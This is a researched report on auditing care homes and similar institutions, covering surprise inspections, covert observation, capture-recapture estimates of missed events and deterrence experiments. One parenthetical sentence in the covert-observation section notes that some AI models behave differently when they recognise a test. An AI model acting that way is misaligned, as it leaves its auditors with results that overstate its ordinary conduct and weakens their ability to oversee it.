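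Two other studies suggest that surprise matters more for some standards and institutions than for others. Hinchcliff and colleagues describe an Australian trial in which 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices received two days' notice of an inspection instead of the usual four months or a year. More of them failed than at their previous inspection, mostly because of lower ratings for clinical care. Ratings for administration were similar. This makes sense, because good clinical care depends on what staff do that day, while a written complaints policy is there even when nobody expects an inspector. But the organisations volunteered, and the trial was too small for firm conclusions.

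The other study, from 1996, compared announced and unannounced inspections of American childcare centres. Centres that had done well with notice did equally well without it, but those that had done badly did even worse. Chance alone would normally make the weaker centres improve, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one. The finding therefore gives some support to using surprise visits mainly for institutions with poor results.

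### Open and covert observation

Trials that compare announced and unannounced audits cannot measure the whole effect of observation, because staff see the inspectors in both cases. Researchers can measure that effect by comparing what open and covert observers record.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation at a hospital in Taiwan. (The Hawthorne effect is another name for reactivity.) Trained staff, mostly nurses, openly recorded whether colleagues cleaned their hands when they should. Other observers, mostly medical students on placement, did the same secretly, memorising short codes and writing them down later. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, location and time.

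Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of occasions when observed openly and on 55% when observed covertly. The gap varied widely between groups.

| Group or place | Open observation | Covert observation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

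The ranking of nursing homes stayed partly the same despite the changes that inspections caused, but open observation reversed the order of nurses and physicians. Nurses looked much better than physicians when observed openly and slightly worse when observed covertly. An auditor who compares two wards should therefore not assume that the observer's presence affects both equally.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the observers. The students relied on memory and earned $0.30 for each observation, while the open observers were unpaid and chose their own times. Nurses may also have judged other nurses generously. But all the observers had nearly the same training and passed the same test, so these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

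More recently, *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (Zand, Sanaei and colleagues, 2025) found no overall gap in nine intensive care units at a hospital in Shiraz, Iran. Staff cleaned their hands on 58.4% of occasions when observed openly and 60.3% when observed covertly. Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff are used to being watched and take infection seriously, or that they noticed the covert observers. Intensive care also had one of the smaller gaps in Taiwan, which fits the first explanation. The open and covert samples in Shiraz were not closely matched, since nurses accounted for 74% of the open observations but only 49% of the covert ones.

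These studies measured behaviour and did not involve a record. The method could help with records too, but it would need a covert observer who could follow whole medicines rounds without arousing suspicion. (Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which creates a similar problem for anyone auditing them.)

### Why the results differ

The Danish trial found that knowing the date of an audit had little effect, while the Taiwanese study found that being watched had a large effect. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. If staff improve as soon as inspectors walk in, announced and unannounced visits will give similar results, and both will overstate ordinary performance.

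How quickly people can change their behaviour also matters. A nurse can clean her hands as soon as she sees an auditor. Rahman, Simmons and Schnelle, in *Improve Quality?*, describe a supervisor who stands in a dining room and records whether residents at risk of weight loss get physical help, a prompt to eat and some conversation. A care worker can easily offer a few more prompts while the supervisor is there, but cannot give ten residents unhurried help at once. Chen and Dillender found larger increases in staffing where more nurses and assistants lived nearby, so the ability to respond seems to matter as well as the willingness.

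Improvements may disappear when the observers leave. In a 1998 study by Schnelle and colleagues, described in a National Academies Press report, the condition of incontinent nursing home residents improved only while research staff provided or monitored their care. The study does not isolate the effect of observation, because the research staff sometimes provided the care themselves.

Signing a chart takes little time or effort, so it is probably more like hand washing than staffing in how easily it changes under observation. The chart for an observed round may therefore look too good even if the care itself is typical. Auditors could avoid this problem by copying earlier weeks' charts when they arrive, but they would have to check those charts against something other than observers' notes, such as tablet counts.

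### What notice costs and saves

Advance notice helps when an inspection depends on particular people and documents. Klerks and colleagues concluded that announced visits are the best way to assess how a home is organised. Managers can gather policies and training records beforehand and make sure the right people are available.

Advance notice can also protect patients from disruption to their care. CQC's older guidance gave this as the reason it usually announced inspections of general practices. CQC usually inspected residential homes unannounced, but it might telephone a small home first to check that somebody was in.

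Preparing for an announced visit takes time, and Hinchcliff and colleagues report that many health workers believe it takes staff away from patients. A visit without notice at least prevents months of preparation. Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the burden on homes. In Denmark, surveyors who arrived early had no trouble finding the staff or information they needed, and hospital staff gave positive feedback, perhaps partly because nothing depended on the results. But Hinchcliff and colleagues note that unannounced inspections can make health workers anxious and leave them feeling tested.

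Secrecy creates problems for the inspecting agency too. Officials have to keep the date from leaking, and a leak is particularly harmful because everyone else will believe the visit was a surprise. Random timing is also harder to fit around other work. American agencies already struggle to do enough inspections, and they must sometimes begin investigating a serious complaint within two days.

CMS recently decided to shorten some inspections. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the change, reports that from September 2026 inspectors would carry out fewer activities and sample fewer residents at about 12% of nursing homes, those CMS considers lower risk. If agencies used the time saved to visit other homes at less predictable intervals, they might recover some of the benefit that Gandhi and colleagues estimated.

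An auditor can give different amounts of notice for different parts of a visit. For example, the auditor could arrive unannounced to copy the charts and watch a medicines round, then make an appointment to discuss policies with the manager the following week. At a small home where the auditor has to telephone first, they could export the electronic charts before calling.

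## How much can a small audit tell, and what do both sources miss?

An audit of a few dozen events can expose a badly kept record, but it can't show that a record is nearly complete. If observers watch 60 doses and find every one on the chart, staff may still be leaving out as many as one in 20. Observers miss events too, and some events appear in neither their notes nor the chart. Auditors can use the overlap between the two sources to estimate how many events both sources missed, although the estimate will be too low if the events that staff fail to record are also the ones that observers fail to see.

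### An audit that finds nothing

Let *q* be the omission rate, the share of events missing from the record, and assume each event has the same chance of going unrecorded, independently of the others. Each observed event then has a 1 − *q* chance of being in the record, so the chance that all *n* observed events are in it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one omission is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

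If an institution omits 2% of events from its records, an audit that observes 100 events has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least one omission. The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the audit.

| Events observed | Omission rate 1% | Omission rate 2% | Omission rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 60 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

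American surveyors who watch the minimum of 25 doses would more often than not see no omissions at a home that leaves out 2%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the omission rate when an audit finds no omissions. By convention, this limit is the rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 60 events without an omission, the limit is 3/60, or 5% (4.9% without the approximation). Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 events without an omission.

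In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases.

An upper limit of 5% doesn't mean that the omission rate is probably near 5%, since a home with perfect records would get the same result. The limit is also a poor basis for ranking homes. If one home has no omissions in 60 events and another has one, an auditor might use the rule of three to give the first a rate of 5% but give the second its observed rate of 1.7%, which would rank the home with the clean audit lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in comparisons.

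The *n* in these formulas is the number of events, which can be far smaller than the number of people in an audit. The German check of restraint forms covered 206 residents and found one unrecorded belt. If about a quarter of those residents were under restraint, as in the study's 30 homes overall, the check tested only about 54 restraints. One omission in 54 is compatible with an omission rate of up to about 8.5%, so this good result is weaker evidence than one omission in 206 would be.

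Small samples also limit what auditors learn when they do find omissions. On the evening shift described earlier, four of 40 doses were missing from the chart. The 95% confidence interval for the omission rate is about 3% to 24%, so the home may usually record anywhere from 76% to 97% of doses on such evenings.

### Sixty doses from one nurse

Even these wide limits are too narrow if the doses all come from one shift. Doses on the same round share a nurse and a workload, so staff tend to record them all well or all badly.

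Suppose ten nurses in a home give equal numbers of doses. Nine sign for every dose and the tenth fails to sign for one in five, so the overall omission rate is 2%. An auditor who watches ten doses from each nurse has an 89% chance of catching an omission (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor who watches 100 doses from one randomly chosen nurse has only about a 10% chance, because nine times in ten that nurse will be one who signs for every dose.

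Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of events in each cluster, such as a nurse or a shift, and *r* measures how alike events in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of events divided by the design effect. If *r* is 0.05, 60 doses from one nurse give as much information as about 15 independent ones, and a clean audit rules out only omission rates above about 18%. Ten doses from each of six nurses are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

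Auditors seldom know *r* in advance. *Implementation of an educational module on nosocomial infection control measures*, a hospital trial, assumed 0.05 with 16 nurses per hospital. This gave a design effect of 1.75 and raised the number of nurses needed in each group from 93 to 163. *Implementing advance care planning in nursing homes* used both 0.02 and 0.05. Neither trial concerned missing signatures, and a nurse's habit of signing or not signing could easily produce a higher figure, as in the home with one careless nurse, where *r* is about 0.18.

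### Estimating what both sources missed

The calculations so far assume that observers see every event. Suppose a home recorded 60 events, all real, and observers saw 50 in the same period, with 40 events appearing in both sources. Together, the sources contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different events. Any events that both missed are not in this total and have to be estimated.

The observed events can serve as a test of the record. It contains 40 of the 50, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the events that happened, then 60 is 80% of the total, and the total is 75. In general, if *N* is the total, *n*₁ the number recorded, *n*₂ the number observed and *m* the number in both, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, which gives

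*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

About five events therefore appear in neither source. Hazra (2015) derives the same number directly in *Estimating Hidden Events* by multiplying the 20 events found only in the record by the 10 found only in the notes and dividing by the 40 found in both. Hazra's formula for the standard error gives about 3 here, so the 95% confidence interval for the total number of events is roughly 69 to 81. The bottom of that range is impossible because the auditors already know of 70 events.

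This arithmetic is often called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count wild animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turned up in a later catch. In *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, Sekar and Deming (1949) applied it to official records. According to Hazra, they compared registrars' lists of births and deaths around Singur, in West Bengal, with lists from a house-to-house canvass, and estimated that more events had happened than the two lists contained.

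Hazra also describes a 1999 study that used the method to estimate murders in South Carolina in 1877 and 1878. The state archives omitted at least 58% of the murders, the main newspaper omitted at least 30%, and at least 20% appeared in neither.

The method does not improve on the simple completeness figure. In the example, 60 of 75 is 80%, the same share that auditors get by tracing the 50 observed events to the record. Both figures are accurate only if the observed events are typical of all events.

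### When the same events escape both sources

Suppose 100 events happen, 60 by day and 40 at night. Staff record 90% of the day events and 20% of the night events. Observers, working independently, catch the same percentages. The table shows the average result.

| | Events that happened | In the record | Observed | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 | 54 | 54 | 48.6 | 60 |
| Night | 40 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 40 |
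| Day and night combined | 100 | 62 | 62 | 50.2 | 77 |

An auditor who ignores the time of day would estimate 77 events instead of 100, and completeness of 81% (50.2 of 62) instead of 62%. Both errors arise because most of the observed events are day events, which staff record well.

Separate estimates for day and night add up to the correct 100. Sekar and Deming proposed this remedy, and Hazra lists groups they had in mind, such as small areas, age classes, and births at home or in institutions. The chance of capture has to be roughly equal within each group, so splitting by shift would not help if that chance depended instead on whether a resident can complain.

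Small groups also give very uncertain estimates. An audit can find only a whole number of matches, not 1.6. If it found one, the night estimate would be 64, and if it found two, 32. About one time in five it would find none, and the formula would give no answer. The standard error of the night estimate is about 25, more than half of the estimate itself. With ten times as many nights, the standard error would be about a fifth of the estimate.

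A better remedy is to make the observers equally likely to catch an event at any hour. If they caught half of all events at every hour, they would see 50, of which 31 would be in the record, and the estimate would be 62 × 50 / 31 = 100, even if the record were as uneven as before. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) lists among the method's assumptions that every event has an equal chance of being captured in at least one of the two sources.

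Neither remedy finds events that neither source could capture. If staff also shoved residents 20 times behind closed doors, where nobody would record it and no observer could go, the estimate would still be 100, and nothing in the three counts would look wrong. The comparison with hospital bills that found 43% of serious falls unreported has a similar gap, because it could not count falls that no hospital billed for.

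Contact between the two sources also distorts the estimate. If the observer's presence reminds a nurse to sign, too many events will appear in both sources, and the estimated total will be too low. Copying from one source to the other has the same effect. *Use of the Chandrasekar-Deming Technique in the Liberian Fertility Survey* (Rumford, 1970) describes how a national survey tried to prevent copying. Local registrars asked households about births, deaths and moves every month, and supervisors asked again every six months without the registrars' forms. Supervisors earned $1 for each birth or death that the registrar had missed, so copying the registrar's list would have earned them nothing. Because this payment gave supervisors a reason to invent events, a third person checked with the household whenever the two records disagreed.

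In one division, 196 moves appeared on both lists, 486 only on the registrars' list and 147 only on the supervisors'. The formula estimates that both missed another 365. Rumford thought this figure might be true but was too large to publish, and blamed it on the registrars' advantage, since they visited more often and kept a list of each household. But the method does not need two equally good sources, and editors who compared household sizes had already found 149 moves that neither source had reported. The real number may even have been above 365, because a family that had left might be missing from both lists.

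### False entries and failed matches

False entries in the record inflate the estimated total. If the record contained ten invented events as well as the 60 real ones, the formula would give 70 × 50 / 40, or about 88 events instead of 75. The completeness figure would stay at 80%, because it measures the share of observed events that were recorded. Observers' mistakes affect both figures. If their notes included five events that never happened, the estimated total would rise to about 83 and completeness would fall to 73%.

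On the evening shift, six of the 42 entries matched no observed dose. If all six were real doses that the observers missed, the formula would give 42 × 40 / 36, or about 47 doses. If all six were false, it would give 36 × 40 / 36, or 40. The auditor therefore has to investigate unmatched entries before using the formula.

Matching errors can distort the estimate more because *m* is usually the smallest of the three counts. Overlooking five of the 40 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 75 to 86, and adding five false ones would lower it to 67, fewer than the 70 events the sources actually contain. False matches are easy to make because 60 entries and 50 observations form 3,000 possible pairs, of which only 40 are correct. A rule that wrongly links 0.2% of the others would create about six false matches. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical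 reviews* (2024) estimates the true overlap from the number of links and the accuracy of the linking. For example, if a trial showed that a matching rule finds 90% of true matches and makes no false ones, 36 links would imply 40 matches.

Youkee, Soley-Bori and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, faced this problem in Freetown, Sierra Leone. A register at two hospitals contained 345 fatal strokes. A separate household survey, in which doctors determined causes of death from interviews about the deceased, found 46. Four people appeared in both. The researchers used Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result to reduce errors in small samples. It gave an estimate of 3,251 deaths, which would make the register 10.6% complete.

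But name spellings and reported ages vary a lot in Sierra Leone, and many people share a few surnames. When Youkee and colleagues assumed that they had found only half of the true matches, four of eight, the estimate fell to 1,806. When they also allowed for wrong diagnoses in the survey, it fell to 1,268 and completeness rose to 27.2%. They acknowledge that choosing one half was arbitrary.

Their confidence interval for the first completeness figure, 9.6% to 11.7%, is much too narrow, apparently because it was calculated as if the total of 3,251 were known. Their own interval for that total runs from 809 to 5,694, which would put completeness anywhere between 6% and 43%. The register clearly missed most fatal strokes, but four matches are too few for a more precise figure.

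A narrow time window can also hide matches. In *Inventory study on completeness of tuberculosis case notifications in Poland in 2018*, 534 patients in the 2018 laboratory data were not in that year's national register. Of these, 456 were in the register for another year, so only 78 were missing from it entirely. The two sources shared 3,789 patients, and 286 were only in the register. By the two-source formula, about six patients were missing from both sources (286 × 78 / 3,789).

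### A cancer register and a random sample

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, used random sampling to make one source independent of the other. They wanted to know how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients from five Atlanta-area hospitals had had a recurrence. After checks, the hospital reports contained 64 recurrences. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, including 12 of the 64.

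The ordinary formula gives 64 × 31 / 12, or about 165 cases. Doerfler and colleagues knew the total number of patients, so they could improve slightly on this by keeping the 64 known cases and estimating only the rest. Of the 200 sampled patients, 188 were not known cases, and 19 of these (10.1%) had had a recurrence. Applying that share to all 965 patients without a known recurrence adds 97.5 cases, for a total of 161.5 (95% interval 130.1 to 203.5). The hospital reports were therefore about 40% complete, with that interval implying a range of 31% to 49%.

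Even if the hospitals reported recurrences selectively, this would not bias the estimate, because every patient had the same chance of being sampled, whatever the reports contained. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which covers the same register, recommends drawing the sample at the end of the follow-up period and without regard to the existing reports.

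But the reviewers may have made mistakes. The sample included 15 patients whose reported recurrence had passed the earlier checks, and the reviewers decided that three of them had not had a recurrence. Doerfler and colleagues accepted that decision. The reviewers also could not find a recurrence that was missing from the medical record.

A care home could copy this design for anything that lasts, such as pressure ulcers. The auditor would draw residents at random from the full list and have a nurse from elsewhere examine their skin. Nobody has a list of every fall or dose in a home, so for brief events the auditor has to sample times and places instead.

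Whatever the design, auditors should publish *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* for each group. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2026) withdrew a study of road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia because readers could not reproduce its estimates from the police and hospital counts in its tables. The editors could not find out why because they could not obtain the underlying data. One of the researchers disagreed with the retraction.

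### Choosing times and places

An auditor can start by listing every shift in every unit of the home. Two units with three shifts a day have 168 shifts in four weeks. Drawing a few at random from each kind of shift, separately for weekdays and weekends, guarantees that the audit includes some nights and weekends. Somebody who has not seen the record should make the draw and keep it secret. Random dates are harder for staff to predict than a roughly annual inspection.

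Several short visits are usually better than one long one because they include more nurses. *A twenty-four-hour observational study of hand hygiene compliance among health-care workers* also counted at most four hand-washing opportunities per worker, so no single person could dominate the result. Its observers worked covertly and covered a full 24 hours in each ward.

Very short visits may limit how much staff change their behaviour because they are being watched. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers stayed for only 15 minutes at a time because earlier work suggested that staff clean their hands more once an observer has been there for about that long. They also worked through a list of every room in each unit. But they came mostly on weekdays during the day shift, so their results may not apply to nights. Fifteen minutes is also too short to follow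 a whole medicines round.

Observers collect more events per hour during busy periods. The schedule in *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* picked times at random, but from periods of high activity and only some weekend shifts. This is efficient if staff behave the same way at quiet times, which the auditor can't know without observing those times too. American guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, warns that covert observation gives biased results when observers oversample certain staff, shifts or areas.

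Auditors can still oversample some shifts if they correct for it. Night shifts, for example, may produce so few events that observers need extra nights to learn anything. In the example with 60 day events and 40 night events, the record was 90% complete by day and 20% at night. Observers who saw equal numbers of day and night events would get an average of 55%. Weighting each rate by its share of all events gives the correct figure, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

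The weights can't come from the record, which would put only 8 of 62 events at night in this example. Random blocks can provide them instead. If observers see six events on three randomly chosen nights out of 28, the best estimate for all 28 nights is 56 events. This assumes the observers miss nothing while they are there, and three nights give only a rough estimate.

American nursing home inspections still lean heavily towards office hours. According to PALTmed, an association for clinicians in long-term care, at least 10% of standard surveys must begin in the early morning, in the evening or at a weekend, and at least half of those must begin on a Saturday or Sunday. If office hours run from eight to six on weekdays, about 70% of the week falls outside them. Surveys continue on consecutive days, including weekends, so surveyors see more of those hours than the 10% suggests, but by the second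 day staff know the surveyors are there.

Sampling places is harder than sampling times because observers cannot decently follow residents into the toilet or stand in a bedroom all night. In these places the auditor has to rely on physical traces, such as bruises, wet bedding and tablet counts. The audit report should name the rooms and hours that observers never covered, and its completeness figure should not extend to them.

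## Do unannounced audits make records more truthful?

An unannounced audit gives staff a reason to write the truth if they expect auditors to find false entries and somebody to act on them. Field experiments in India and Indonesia suggest that checks can make records more truthful. But the clearest fall in false reporting came from a reform that combined surprise rechecks with new rules about who chose and paid the auditors, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to surprise.

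### The deterrence argument

Suppose a care worker can save time worth *c* = 8 euros by signing for a night check without making it. Let *p* be the chance that auditors examine that entry, *d* the chance that they detect it is false if they do, and *F* the penalty. On average, the false entry costs the worker *p* × *d* × *F*, so it is not worth making when

*p* × *d* × *F* > *c*

If auditors detect half of the false entries they examine (*d* = 0.5) and the penalty is 400 euros, *p* must exceed 8 / (0.5 × 400), or 4%.

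Here *p* is the chance that auditors examine a particular entry, which can be far lower than the chance that they visit the home. If they visit on one random night a year, the home is certain to be audited, but each night's entries have only a 1 in 365 chance (about 0.3%) of being examined. The penalty would then have to exceed 5,840 euros. Auditors can raise *p* without more visits if they also check past nights, for example by comparing the log with corridor footage from randomly chosen nights.

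Auditors should choose nights at random because a predictable audit loses most of its deterrent effect. Suppose they can cover 5% of nights. If they draw the nights at random and keep them secret, a false entry costs 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10 euros on average, more than the 8 euros it saves. If staff can predict the nights, they can avoid false entries on that 5% and make them without risk on the other 95%. American nursing homes can roughly guess when inspectors will come, and they adjust their staffing in much this way. Another audit should also be possible soon after the last one, so that staff can't relax as soon as the auditors leave.

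The penalty also has to grow with the number of false entries. Suppose the worker pays 400 euros once, however many false entries the auditors find. There is a 5% chance of an audit, and if there is an audit, the auditors have a separate 50% chance of detecting each false entry. The sums are as follows.

| False entries in one night | Value of time saved | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8 | €10.00 |
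| 2 | €16 | €15.00 |
| 3 | €24 | €17.50 |
| 5 | €40 | €19.38 |

A worker who would lose by falsifying one check would gain by falsifying two or more. A penalty of 400 euros for each falsified entry detected would remove this incentive.

The same inequality applies to omissions. If a home leaves a fall out of its records, *c* is what it gains by hiding the fall. But *d* is zero if auditors only check recorded entries against evidence, because that cannot reveal an unrecorded fall.

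### Where the argument fails

The inequality applies only to people who weigh the saving against the risk. The Copenhagen nurses who seem to have ticked nearly every item on the surgical checklist by habit probably didn't do this. A form that requires a specific observation might help them more than a larger fine.

When the workload is impossible, as in the eight-hour shift with ten hours of tasks described earlier, no penalty can make staff truthfully sign for every task. They can leave boxes blank, but managers may punish that too. If a blank box brings a reprimand that the worker would pay 20 euros to avoid, a false entry saves 28 euros instead of 8, and *p* must exceed 14% instead of 4% to deter it. Hiring more staff or requiring fewer tasks would help more than extra audits.

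Deterrence also fails if nobody applies the penalty. Staff respond to the penalty they expect, and if they have never seen anyone punished, they may expect *F* to be close to zero. In that case, even auditing every night would not deter them.

### Teachers and cameras in Rajasthan

In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied 113 single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India, run by a charity, Seva Mandir. The charity visited occasionally and threatened to dismiss teachers who were often away, but it dismissed nobody during the study. Just before the experiment, 44% of teachers were absent.

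In 57 schools chosen at random, Seva Mandir gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for ten days or fewer and 50 rupees for each extra day. Teachers in the other 56 schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

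The researchers also visited every school unannounced once a month and found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the others. These visits only measured the effect of the cameras and the pay, since both groups of schools received them and teachers knew the visits would not affect their jobs. In the comparison schools, absence stayed high despite surprise visits from both the researchers and the charity, as the inequality predicts when nobody applies a penalty.

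The timing of absences suggests that the bonus affected attendance. Teachers who had worked too few days to earn any bonus that month became more likely to turn up when a new month gave them another chance to earn one, even though the camera was there throughout. Teachers who were already earning the bonus showed no such increase.

Duflo and colleagues' main result concerns attendance, but they also compared the photographs with what their visitors saw in 1,337 cases, and the two agreed in 80%. In another 13%, the school was open but the photographs did not count as a valid day, often because they were less than five hours apart. In the other 7%, the photographs were valid but the visitor found the school closed, usually because the teacher had left partway through the day and come back. Most of the disagreements therefore cost the teacher money, so there was little sign of cheating. The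 study did not compare the photographs with an older attendance register, so it cannot show that the cameras made the records more truthful.

### Road accounts in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) directly tested how audits affect accounts. Each of 608 Indonesian villages was about to build a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800, and had to report what it spent on materials and labour. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, villagers learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a public meeting.

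The audits were therefore announced, but nobody told the villagers that engineers would inspect the finished roads to measure the audits' effect. The engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. The survey team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. To avoid mistaking ordinary waste for theft, the researchers built four short test roads and measured how much material is lost in honest construction.

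In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.058). Including smaller works such as culverts raises the difference to 9.1 points, which is significant (*p* = 0.034).

The accounts seem to have become more truthful because villages put more material and paid labour into the roads. Each village had to account for its whole grant, so it could not simply report a smaller total. Olken found that actual spending rose while reported spending did not fall, although this breakdown was not statistically significant. In a care home, the equivalent would be staff carrying out more of the checks they sign for.

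Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing even though an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly failures to follow procedure. For example, half of the villages had not kept their daily spending ledger properly, and 17% lacked receipts for some spending. Such gaps are suspicious but do not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In terms of the inequality, *p* was close to 100%, but *d* and *F* were small. The effect was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years. Missing spending fell to an estimated 6% in those villages, which suggests that public exposure can work as a penalty where courts do not punish officials.

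Some officials may also have found other ways to benefit. Their relatives got more of the project jobs when an audit was certain, and the auditors did not check who was working on the road. Olken notes that officials may have had innocent reasons, such as hiring people they trusted to work hard.

Audits can also weaken other checks. The same experiment encouraged villagers in some places to attend the meetings where officials explained their spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that the encouragement greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a promised audit but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. Similarly, relatives and senior nurses in care homes might stop reading charts if they expected inspectors to do it.

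### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

The deterrence argument depends on auditors reporting what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must have a yearly environmental audit, many auditors did not. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one could cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings they reported.

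Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an auditing reform in 473 plants in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice to the plant. In the second year, auditors whose reports came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

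Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the comparison plants. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously alike, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

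Across all pollutants, comparison plants passed 29 percentage points more often in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' readings. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. Plants under the reform also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about their pollution.

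The engineers' visits were unannounced, but plants knew when the auditors would come. Some may have run their filters harder that day, which would make an honest audit reading lower than the engineers' later one. But plants under the reform also knew their audit dates, so preparation alone cannot explain why the gap between the two readings was so much smaller at those plants.

Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that incentives can make written reports more truthful. It cannot isolate the effect of surprise, because the reform introduced several changes at once. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money had a separate effect. Auditors in the comparison group also reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a recheck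 matters by itself.

The old system already allowed severe penalties. The regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' licences and cancel their reports on other plants. But its staff thought the audits so unreliable that they barely reviewed them, which gave auditors little reason to fear these penalties.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Random assignment stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, but Gujarat combined it with central payment and rechecks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine auditors' credibility.

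### Rechecking the inspectors

Public inspectors miss problems too, even though the homes they inspect do not pay them. In the United States, federal inspectors repeat some of the state agencies' nursing home inspections soon afterwards. *Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from 2002 to 2007. In about 15%, the federal team found that state inspectors had missed at least one problem that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70%, state inspectors had missed at least one problem that could cause more than minimal harm.

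These figures do not give a national error rate, because the homes that federal teams revisited were not a representative sample. The results also varied widely between states. In nine states, at least a quarter of the repeat inspections found a serious problem that the first inspection had missed, and in seven states none did. The most commonly missed problems were in quality of care, such as failures to prevent pressure sores or to make sure residents had enough to eat and drink.

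Some of these misses were probably due to a lack of skill. Federal staff who accompanied state inspectors noted weaknesses in how they investigated problems and analysed their findings. GAO later sent questionnaires to state inspectors and their agencies' directors to find out why inspections understated problems. *GAO looks into why nursing home evals are flawed* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2010) reports that the causes GAO identified included staff shortages, inexperience and pressure from the nursing home industry. Industry pressure can influence inspectors in much the same way as payment by the audited party, because they can avoid an argument by overlooking a problem.

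Federal teams must re-inspect at least 5% of the homes each state inspects in a year, far less than the 20% in Gujarat. These rechecks are useful only if the second team is independent of the first. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026) found that CMS hires some of the same contractors for rechecks that states hire for ordinary inspections, so a company could end up judging its own work or a customer's. CMS also couldn't easily tell which state inspections contractors had carried out.

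Inspectors must also follow up on what they find. HHS OIG reviewed 700 problems that inspectors had cited and found that for 326 of them (47%), state agencies could not show they had checked whether the home had fixed the problem. A home that learns it can just promise to improve has less reason to fear the next audit.

### Feedback from actors posing as patients

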